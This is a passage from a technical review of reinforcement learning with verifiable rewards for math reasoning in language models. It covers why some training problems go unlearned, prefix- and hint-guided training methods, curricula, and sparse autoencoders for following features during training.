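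One solution with a score of 1 concerns a babysitter who earns \$1 for the first hour, \$2 for the second and so on up to \$6, after which the cycle repeats. The task is to find his earnings for 39 hours. Six full cycles bring in \$126 and the last three hours \$6, for a total of \$132. The model calculated \$22 for the first eight hours instead of \$24, added \$11 twice for no valid reason, and multiplied the resulting \$44 by 3. This also gives \$132, so the solution receives the full reward.

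A low score doesn't always mean the answer was an accident. Another solution got a 2 because it began with a false claim about the sides of a trapezoid, but it ended with the right formula and height. The scores come from a single model, so they are better suited to comparing groups than to judging individual solutions.

### Practice on related problems

For each unlearnable problem, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems that the same strategy would solve. GPT-5 also broke the original into subproblems whose answers lead to its solution, and Gemini-2.5-pro checked the answers. The model learned the subproblems even faster than it had learned the original learnable problems, but it made little progress on the unlearnable ones. It improved slightly on them after 60 steps, but validation pass@16 had been falling since about step 20, which suggests it was overfitting to the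 training problems.

The related problems often had different gradients too. One unlearnable problem is to find the positive integer $x$ with $x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)+1=379^2$. The left side is the square of $x^2+3x+1$, so $x$ is 18. A new version changed only the variable's name and the number 379, which became 991. The gradient similarity for this set of variants was only 0.30.

Training on easier material first didn't help either. Chen and colleagues trained the model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving, then continued on an equal mix of unlearnable and other problems. This improved neither the success rate nor the quality of the reasoning on the unlearnable problems, and validation accuracy dropped when the mix changed.

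Mid-training, a further stage of pretraining before reinforcement learning, did raise gradient similarity. Chen and colleagues compared the Llama-3.2-3B base model with two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made by training it on 20 billion more tokens. Hard MATH problems had higher gradient similarity to the rest of the training set in both OctoThinker models than in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that mid-training repairs representations that reinforcement learning can't, but they didn't test whether more of the hard problems became learnable.

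### Does low similarity mean a flawed representation?

Chen and colleagues found a correlation between low gradient similarity and poor learning, mostly in one model with 0.5 billion parameters. They did not change any problem's gradient similarity to test whether the problem then became learnable. This evidence does not establish the claim, in their summary for the conference page, that the model "lacks a coherent internal grasp" of the unlearnable problems.

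The gradient also depends on which correct solutions the model samples. If it reached 18 by trial and error on one version of the integer problem and through the algebraic identity on another, the gradients would differ even if the network represented the two problems in the same way. Low similarity could therefore result from poor solutions. The fine-tuning experiment is evidence against this, since better solutions didn't help, but it used only 200 of them for the unlearnable problems.

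High similarity is just as hard to interpret, because it covers everything the rollouts have in common, including layout and phrasing. A cosine above 0.7 doesn't have to mean shared mathematics, and even shared mathematics wouldn't guarantee a benefit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that overlap between problems determines which preferences carry over, but that a problem benefits only if those preferences suit it. The outcome for that problem also depends on the base model's initial tendencies.

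Sampling noise explains part of the difference. A hard problem has fewer correct rollouts, so its average gradient is noisier, and noise lowers the cosine between two problems' gradients. Suppose the noise in a single rollout's gradient has ten times the squared length of the true gradient. With $K$ correct rollouts on each problem, the expected cosine falls to about $1/(1+10/K)$ of its true value, which is 44% for $K=8$ and 87% for $K=65$. Easy problems would then appear almost twice as similar as hard ones, even if the true similarities were equal.

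In the replication, the median number of correct rollouts was 8 for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. Easy problems appeared 2.33 times as similar to one another as unlearnable problems did. With exactly 11 correct rollouts per problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had at least 11 correct rollouts, and the model solved those more often than the rest, so 1.54 isn't a corrected ratio for all 71.

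This noise should affect the original study less, because it drew 1,000 rollouts per problem, compared with 200 in the replication. In the example above, five times as many correct rollouts would reduce the apparent ratio from almost 2 to about 1.2. Some difference in gradient similarity is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The same noise makes the mid-training result harder to interpret. If mid-training makes a model solve hard problems more often, each problem has more correct rollouts, and the measured similarity rises even if the true gradients are no more alike.

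### Slow learning and unstable labels

The replication also found that the model improved slowly on the "unlearnable" problems, so the label is too strong. Over 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 4.2 percentage points on unlearnable problems, 11.2 on learnable ones and 38.0 on easy ones. The replication limited each rollout to 1,024 tokens, while the original allowed 5,120, so the exact rates may not apply to the original training.

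Which problems get the label depends heavily on how researchers combine their training runs. The replication started with 292 problems that had a success rate of 10% or less. Excluding every problem that went unrewarded in at least one of five runs left 74, while excluding only those that went unrewarded in all five left 228. Using a single run left between 145 and 150. The first rule, which the original study also used, excludes some problems because of bad luck. Of the 218 it excluded, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test of 128 attempts per problem.

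Adding more runs makes this worse. A problem's success rate has to stay below 10% in every run, which favours problems with a rate near zero. But the problem also has to earn a reward in every run, which removes those same problems. With enough runs, almost none would be left. Taking one large sample of rollouts per problem works better. By the replication's estimate, two independent sets of 40 rollouts per problem would agree on about 80% of the problems that either set labels as hard. With eight rollouts the agreement falls to 63%, and reaching 90% would take about 242 rollouts.

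These numbers are specific to one small model and a 10% threshold. They make it risky to call an individual problem unlearnable, but they don't contradict the finding that some groups of problems improve much more slowly than others.

### Long plateaus and sudden success

Chen and colleagues report in a footnote that with longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell. The model could therefore learn these problems, but what it learned may have been of little use on others, as would happen if it had memorised particular answers.

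A sudden rise can also have a better cause. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that has to apply a series of operations in the right order. It can already perform each operation, so training only has to teach it which one comes next. The reward depends only on the final state, and longer series are harder. At first, most rewards on long series come from lucky guesses, whose gradients point in random directions. Meanwhile, training on shorter series keeps improving the network's ability to find the next operation. Once this ability is good enough, success on the longer series rises quickly.

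How long the model takes to start learning a harder level depends on the gap in difficulty between levels. Huang and colleagues prove that if each level is many times longer than the one before, the reward on the next level plateaus near zero for a long time. If the lengths differ only by a modest factor $R$, the plateau is shorter by a factor of roughly $d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$ or more, where $d$ is the number of possible states and $C$ is the length of the shortest series in the mix. Similarly, in their experiments with multiplying numbers of different lengths, a smooth range of lengths produced steady progress, while large gaps led to delayed jumps or to plateaus that never ended.

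Another explanation for unlearnable problems is that the training set may lack problems of intermediate difficulty that would prepare the model for them. Neither the subproblems nor the easy-first schedule worked, which counts against at least the simplest form of this explanation. The fall in validation performance also counts against it, because a model that had finally learned a general skill should do better on new problems.

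Sudden success also occurs beyond small models and invented tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by rapid improvement on symbolic programming puzzles in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron. The Qwen model showed the same pattern on simulations of bouncing balls. Continued training later made performance collapse in one of these runs, so the result can depend on when training stops.

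### From no success to the first

The last column of the first table covers problems with no correct rollouts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, study how models first receive a reward on such problems. They record the time to first positive, the first training step at which a correct rollout appears in evaluation. They also count negative-to-positive transitions, where a problem goes from no correct rollouts at one step to at least one at the next.

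Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared failed rollouts on problems the model later solved with failed rollouts on problems it didn't. The failures before a first success showed more uncertainty near the beginning. To measure this, they calculated the entropy $H_t$ over the 20 most likely next tokens at each position and converted it to an effective number of choices, $\rho_t=e^{H_t}$, which is 4 when the model is choosing among four equally likely tokens. They then divided the average of $\rho_t$ over the first fifth of a rollout by its average over the whole rollout. A ratio above 1 means that the model had more effective choices per token in the first fifth than on average across the rollout.

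The ratio tended to be higher before a first success, but it is a weak predictor. In a test on programming problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a similar measure had an AUC of 0.61, which means it would rank a problem about to be solved above one that stays unsolved 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In this test, the signal was clearest in the first half of the rollout instead of the first fifth.

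Many of the transitions between unsolved and solved may reflect chance rather than learning. Zhu and colleagues tested each problem with 64 rollouts in two continuations of the same run. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so about a quarter of such problems would go from unsolved to solved between two tests even if the model did not change, and another quarter would go the other way. On the training problems, the continuation they call good gained 120 problems and lost 116, while the one they call bad gained about 118 and lost about 103, a larger net gain. The good continuation did better on Math-Beyond, a benchmark of problems chosen to test progress beyond the base model. It gained 12 problems there and lost about 5, while the bad one gained about 8 and also lost about 5.

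Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. If the success rate on a problem rises gradually from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%.

Zhu and colleagues used the ratio to design a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). When every rollout in a group is wrong, NAPO gives the rollouts advantages between 0 and −1. It penalizes the rollout with the highest ratio most, even though high-ratio failures look closest to success. The reasoning is that an update can hardly change tokens the model is almost certain of, so a penalty has more effect where plausible alternatives remain.

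| Test | Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base model | 8.6% | 73.3% |
| | GRPO | 28.3% | 70.0% |
| | NAPO | 29.9% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base model | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| | GRPO | 13.5% | 46.7% |
| | NAPO | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | Base model | 4.3% | 39.8% |
| | GRPO | 13.4% | 33.7% |
| | NAPO | 13.5% | 35.9% |

At pass@256, NAPO solved three more problems than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. On Math-Beyond, NAPO still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model.

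A control experiment gave every rollout in an all-wrong group the same advantage of −0.1. NAPO scored 20.2 points higher than this control on AIME 2024 at pass@1, which would put the control at about 10%, close to the untrained model. Penalizing all failures equally seems to have undone most of the benefit of training, although Nie and colleagues' fixed penalty worked well on GSM8K. The comparison supports treating failures differently from one another, but each method's scores come from a single training run.

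With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO raised pass@256 from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. Zhu and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for Qwen, so better tuning might help.

Even on Qwen, NAPO raised pass@256 but barely changed pass@1. The model could solve a few more problems at least once in 256 attempts, but it didn't solve them reliably.

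## Making hard problems yield a signal

Resampling and filtering can't get a signal from a problem the model never solves. To get more successes on hard problems, researchers help the model during training by showing it the beginning of a solution, suggesting a method, or building related problems that it can sometimes solve. This help is absent when people use the model, so these methods should be judged by how often the model solves the original problems on its own after training.

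### More training and more randomness

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary GRPO eventually produced a reward on only about 6% of such problems.

That figure understates what ordinary training achieved. In the final test, the model trained this way solved the hard problems on 13.6% of its attempts, up from 0.6% before training, so it must be able to solve at least 13.6% of them. The test allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt and training only 16,384, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Since the model solved these problems on 0.6% of its attempts even before training, 128 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach.

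Qu and colleagues tried three ways of making the model explore more. None of them made more of the hard problems solvable.

- **An entropy bonus.** Rewarding randomness made the model's choice of tokens so erratic early in training that it never recovered.
- **A higher upper clip limit.** This lets a rare correct rollout change the model more in one update, but entropy rose again. The paper's explanation is that one update can't make a whole unlikely solution probable. It mainly boosts tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe", which many different continuations can follow, and takes probability away from tokens the model was sure of.
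- **Rewarding pass@k.** This objective gives credit to a wrong rollout if other rollouts in its group succeed. With one success in eight and $k=4$, each wrong rollout gets 43% of the reward of the correct one, which weakens the contrast between them. If all eight fail, there is still no signal.

Adding easier problems lowered the final success rate on the hard problems. The rate was 13.6% without them, 8.2% when half the training problems were ones the base model solved about 30% of the time, and 2.2% with 1,000 easy problems.

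### What a higher success rate is worth

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and a hint raises this to 30%. With eight rollouts per group, the share of groups containing both successes and failures rises from

$$1-0.99^8-0.01^8=7.7\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad 1-0.7^8-0.3^8=94.2\%.$$

Now 942 of 1,000 groups yield a signal, up from 77. The mixed groups are also more evenly split, so the average weight $\sigma$ of a group's update rises about sixteenfold, from 0.026 to 0.41.

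But the 30% success rate is for the problem with the hint. Training on these groups teaches the model to solve that version, and its success rate without the hint may stay at 1%.

### Starting from part of a solution

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution, called a prefix:

1. Cut the solution at evenly spaced points and find the shortest prefix from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
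2. Put the problem and the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without their prefixes.

The model trains only on tokens it writes itself, not on the prefix. These are the results without prefixes, in percent. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
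|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with prefixes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

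The gain remains without the prefix, but its size depends on the rest of the training set. With only hard problems, prefixes raised the success rate by two points, although the model solved about 25 more of the 256 problems at least once in 16 attempts. When the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, prefixes raised the success rate by nearly 12 points. The effect on AIME was small in both cases. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

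Supervised fine-tuning on the same human solutions, in full, worked much worse. It left the model at 2.0% on the hard set and cut its AIME score from 48.1 to 33.9. Human solutions are terser than the model's own reasoning, and copying their style seems to have damaged that reasoning.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a prefix helps without one because a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps, so its guided rollouts pass through points it could also reach from the bare problem. Once it has learned to finish from those points, it only has to reach one of them by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without restating or paraphrasing any of the prefix. It then solved more problems with the prefix but did worse without it, as the explanation predicts.

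### Taking the prefix out of the update

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Context GRPO* that methods such as POPE train for the wrong goal. Suppose a model can either copy from the prefix, which always works when a prefix is present, or work the problem out, which succeeds 30% of the time with or without a prefix. Training on prompts that include the prefix favours copying, but a model that always copies solves nothing when the prefix is removed.

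Off-Context GRPO samples rollouts with the prefix but updates the model as it behaves without it. If $h$ is the prefix, the usual ratio for each token becomes

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,h,o_{i,<t})}.$$

If a token has a probability of 90% with the prefix and 30% without it, its ratio is one third, so steps that depend heavily on the prefix get less credit. Omitting this correction and treating guided rollouts as if they had come from the bare problem made training collapse.

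For whole rollouts, the average correction is $p/p_h$ for successes and $(1-p)/(1-p_h)$ for failures, where $p$ and $p_h$ are the success rates without and with the prefix. If the prefix raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the correction multiplies the weight of successes by 1/30 and the weight of failures by 1.4, on average.

In theory, an exact correction makes the average update the same as in ordinary training on the bare problem, apart from how GRPO scales advantages. The prefix can make informative groups more frequent, but it can't, on average, push the model towards a solution it has no chance of producing without the prefix. The practical algorithm only approximates the exact correction, by correcting each token separately, and some of its benefit may come from this approximation.

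Prefixes make problems much easier. In a test on hard MATH problems, the average reward rose from 0.091 without a prefix to 0.790 when the prompt included the whole solution. The 0.790 figure mostly measures whether the model can restate a solution, and the model still failed about one time in five.

The training set was stricter, with 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 64 attempts. For each one, the method chose the shortest of five prefixes, from 20% to 100% of the solution, that gave a success in eight attempts. These are the results without prefixes, averaged over three runs:

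| Training method | Success rate on the 595 problems | Average over three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.7% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| POPE, as rerun by Agrawal and colleagues | 6.8% | 30.3% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% |

Both guided methods taught the model to solve some of the hard problems, but it still failed more than nine in ten attempts. The correction did not improve results on these problems. Its lead on the other tests comes mostly from Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university-entrance questions, where results varied by about two points between runs.

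The results for smaller models are harder to interpret because they come from single runs. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Off-Context GRPO reached 1.3% on the hard training problems, compared with 6.1% for POPE, but scored higher on the other tests, 25.2 against 24.0. Learning to solve the hard problems can't explain that lead. Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models poorly handle the mismatch between guided training and unguided use. Consistent with this, two other guided methods scored below ordinary GRPO at 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, but POPE scored slightly above it at both sizes.

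Giving the model the whole solution also risks rewarding it for reproducing wrong answers, because problems whose stored answers are wrong tend to end up in a set like this one.

### New problems built from hard ones

A trainer can also leave the hard problem out and train on new problems that need the same reasoning. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model of about 120 billion parameters, far larger than the other models here. The method works as follows:

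1. A stronger model, the teacher, solves the hard problem, and a checker confirms the answer.
2. The teacher breaks the problem into up to three easier subproblems with worked solutions. It keeps them only if seeing them helps a weaker model solve the original, then breaks the subproblems down in the same way.
3. The teacher writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
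4. The trainer keeps the new problem if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct solution finishing within the token limit.

The evidence for the second step comes from a test on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. With one solved subproblem in its prompt, the model succeeded on 46.9% of its attempts. In the unlearnability study by Chen and colleagues, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on subproblems made little progress on the original problems. The larger model may be better at using an example, and reading an example is also different from training on it.

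The method found at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 starting problems that had no success in eight attempts. Asking the teacher directly for variants worked for 43.8%. Some of the new problems are flawed, since three judge models unanimously rejected the answers to 8% of a mathematics sample.

Lu and colleagues then tested the model on the original problems. Before training, the model solved 9.5% of them at least once in eight fresh attempts, so some had only looked unsolvable. After training on the new problems, it solved 25.0%, and its success rate per attempt rose from 1.7% to 8.5%. Training on direct variants raised the share solved to 23.2% and the success rate per attempt to 7.0%, so most of the improvement didn't require the elaborate construction. The 1.8-point difference in the share solved is about one standard error.

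The token limit also affects these results. With 16,000 tokens per attempt, training on the new problems raised the average over eight mathematics tests from 61.3 to 69.6. With 32,000 tokens, the average rose only from 75.9 to 77.4, so much of the gain at 16,000 tokens probably came from reaching an answer sooner. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, the trained model still led by 10.9 points, or about five problems, at 32,000 tokens, which suggests that training did more than shorten the model's attempts.

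### Suggesting a method

Writing solutions for hard problems takes an expert or a stronger model. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hints, which are much easier to produce. GPT-4o mini, a small model, generates two for each problem, such as "generating functions" or "parity of sums". Each rollout gets no hint half the time and otherwise gets one of the two at random. GPT-4o mini doesn't have to be able to solve the problems. In a sample of 200, it failed all 16 attempts on about a third of them.

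NudgeRL adds a second term to the training objective. This term uses rollouts written with a hint and adjusts the model's probability of producing them from the problem alone. It raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. This is meant to help the model use what it finds with hints when it isn't given any.

Without hints at test time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% over five tests after NudgeRL training with eight rollouts per problem. After ordinary GRPO training, it averaged 45.4% with eight rollouts and 48.7% with 32. The transfer term appears to be essential. On four of the tests, NudgeRL averaged 59.8% with it and 56.0% without it, almost the same as GRPO's 55.7%.

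However, the lead may be partly luck, since Lee and colleagues used only one random seed. One setting slightly favours successes from whichever hint works more often. Changing it from 1.0 to 1.1 alters the advantages by at most 0.1 before scaling, but it raised the four-test average from 56.7% to 59.8%. If such a small change can move the score by three points, two runs with identical settings but different seeds might differ by as much.

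Hints that helped the model most during sampling were the least useful for training. Training with the two of five hints that most improved pass@16 gave an average of 55.2%, below GRPO. The paper concludes that hints help by making the attempts more varied. This fits the aim of the training method, which uses a general collection of problems rather than ones the model never solves. The paper reports no unguided success rate for never-solved problems, so it can't show whether naming a method would help on them.

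### When easier problems prepare the way

All these methods use outside help. In theory, an ordinary training set can also make hard problems yield a signal if it contains problems of gradually increasing difficulty. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the trainer samples all difficulty levels throughout training, and the order in which the model learns them emerges on its own.

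Their theory relies on strong assumptions: the model is a one-layer transformer, every problem requires the same single skill (choosing the next operation), and harder problems differ only in being longer.

A simplified calculation shows how the signal moves from short problems to long ones. Suppose the model chooses each operation correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, and never reaches the right answer by luck. With eight rollouts per group, the share of groups with mixed rewards is:

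| Chance of choosing the right operation | 4 operations | 16 operations | 64 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% | 1% |
| 97% | 62% | 98% | 71% |

At 80% accuracy, the model learns mostly from the shortest problems. As its accuracy rises, the 16-operation problems begin to give a signal, and training on them prepares the model for the 64-operation problems. Without the 16-operation problems, the model would have to become very accurate using short problems that give less and less signal, which is why large gaps in difficulty lead to long plateaus.

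Mathematics problems don't share a single skill in this way. Training on an algebra problem that the model solves half the time may not help it with a geometry problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts. The low gradient similarities that Chen and colleagues found suggest that this lack of transfer is common among the problems that models fail to learn.

### Fixed schedules and interference

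A trainer can also set the order of the problems. E2H Reasoner, a method that Parashar and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with mostly easy tasks and gradually shifts to hard ones. It improved models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters that made little progress with ordinary reinforcement learning. The easy tasks were important at first, but the trainer had to phase them out to prevent overfitting. In the accompanying theory, a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training if its stages break the hard task down suitably. That condition is difficult to meet for an arbitrary collection of competition problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on all the other problems first did not help with the unlearnable ones.

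POPE's mixtures also suggest that easy problems can hold back progress on hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning for when training keeps improving what already earns rewards at the expense of what doesn't yet. Their version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, gives a problem an average weight proportional to $p(1-p)$, so one solved 30% of the time has about 35 times the weight of one solved 0.6% of the time. If the two problems require different changes to the network, the update mostly favors the easier one.

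The half-easy mixture improved faster on the hard set at first, then levelled off below the run with only hard problems. Interference explains this pattern better than dilution does. With the same number of training steps, the mixture gives each hard problem only half as many attempts, but that should slow progress from the start.

An experiment with just two problems, one easy and one hard, gives more direct but narrower evidence. The model took much longer to learn the hard problem when it also trained on an unrelated easy one than when it trained on the hard one alone. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of a closely related easy problem. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps.

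These results don't refute the implicit curriculum, because POPE's mixtures don't meet the conditions that the curriculum requires. The mixtures combined problems the model solved 30% or 60% of the time with problems it almost never solved, leaving a large gap in difficulty. Qu and colleagues also didn't select the easy problems for skills that the hard ones need, and they kept the easy problems in throughout training, while E2H Reasoner phases them out. A fairer test would fill the gap with related problems that the model solves 2% to 20% of the time.

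Whether to include easy problems also depends on the goal. In POPE's runs without prefixes, adding 1,000 easy problems nearly eliminated the gain on the hard set but raised the AIME score from 49.6 to 61.9. The AIME score rose because many AIME problems are about as hard as the easy set. Prefixes let the model improve on both. A hard problem with its prefix is an intermediate step that is certain to be relevant, since the rest of the solution is the same as for the original problem.

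## Methods for following features inside the network during training

A model that scores higher after RLVR may reason better, present its answers better or run out of tokens less often, and researchers can't tell which from the test score alone. They therefore also examine the network's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute for each token. They usually read these activations from the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it.

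Individual entries of such a vector rarely have a clear meaning, because the network represents many more concepts in the vector than the vector has entries. Some methods below break the vector into more readable parts and compare them across checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different training steps). Others change the vector to see whether the model's output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

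A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation vector $h$ and rewrites it using a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder produces the feature activations $z$, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

$z$ has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than entries in $h$. The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so with $k=64$ at most 64 features describe any token. Each feature $j$ has a direction $v_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If only features 5 and 9 are active, with strengths 3 and 1, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}}+3v_5+v_9$.

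Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ over millions of tokens. This objective includes nothing about reasoning or meaning, so researchers interpret each feature afterwards, often by reading the passages where it is most active.

The resulting dictionary depends partly on the SAE's random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For one part of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Any count of features that appear or disappear during training could therefore change with another SAE seed.

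Very large activations make this worse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extreme values can put most of the variation in a layer's activations along one direction. A top-k SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, so each training run finds its own. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed each one, then checked how many of the top 50 recurred under another seed:

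| Model | Share of variance along one direction | Top 50 recurring, top-k SAE | Top 50 recurring, SAE with a penalty on activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97.0% |

The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. The SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output raised the recurrence of the top 50 features in affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

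Delisle and Tan did not test the Qwen2.5-Math models used in much RLVR research, but Qwen2.5-7B was among the worst cases. Anyone who trains a top-k dictionary on a related model should therefore check for the same problem.

SAEs can find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, these descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

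In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compared dictionaries from random and trained versions of the smallest Pythia model and found only slight similarity. A plausible label is thus weak evidence that training created a feature, especially if the label is a single word.

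### Temporal sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, but a step of reasoning spans many tokens. A feature for checking a result should stay active throughout the check, while a feature for commas should switch on and off. The temporal sparse autoencoder (T-SAE), introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), makes some features stay active across many tokens.

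It divides the features into a steady group and a fast group. If $z^S_t$ holds the steady features' activations at token $t$ and $W_S$ their directions, the reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\lVert h_t-(W_Sz^S_t+b_{\text{dec}})\rVert^2+\lVert h_t-(W_{\text{dec}}z_t+b_{\text{dec}})\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the steady features reconstruct as much as they can on their own, and the second lets the fast features add the remaining detail.

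A contrastive loss then makes the steady features similar on neighbouring tokens and different between texts. Take $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. For pair $i$, let $u_i$ be the steady activations at the later token and $u'_i$ those at the earlier one, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,u'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{s(u_i,u'_j)}}.$$

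With four pairs, activations that are the same on every token give a loss of $\log 4$, or 1.39. The loss falls to 0.74 if each token's activations match its neighbour's perfectly and share nothing with those of the other texts. Features that stay on all the time therefore don't minimize the loss. The full objective adds $L_{\text{con}}$, multiplied by a chosen weight, to $L_{\text{rec}}$.

A steady feature may be unrelated to reasoning, because the topic of a problem, the language of the text and the use of LaTeX notation also persist from one token to the next.

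*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a T-SAE to follow RLVR, on the expectation that reasoning would show up in features that last. The paper also trained an ordinary SAE at the same training step and sorted the 24,576 features in each dictionary by the token on which they were most active. The T-SAE had fewer features that peaked on punctuation or spaces (1,178 against 1,987), but nearly the same number that peaked on reasoning keywords (2,875 against 2,837). About two-thirds of the features in each dictionary peaked on one of 200 common tokens. This comparison gives little reason to think that the T-SAE found more reasoning features or fewer word detectors.

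### ReasonScore

With thousands of features, researchers need an automatic way to pick out those related to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues proposed ReasonScore for this in 2025. It starts from a list of words associated with reasoning, sorted into groups, and gives a high score to features that are active on many of these groups and quiet elsewhere. For feature $i$, the version in the difficulty study is

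$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha}-\frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{-}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activation on the reasoning words and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average on all other tokens. The sums run over every feature in the dictionary. $H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's activation across the word groups, scaled so that it is 1 when the feature responds equally to all groups and 0 when it responds to only one. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much the entropy matters.

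Take two invented features and three groups of words, built around "wait", "therefore" and "suppose". Let both sums be 100 and $\alpha$ be 1.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation on reasoning words | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Division between the three groups | Equal | 90%, 5%, 5% |
| $H$ | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Average activation on other tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReasonScore | 0.0150 | 0.0022 |

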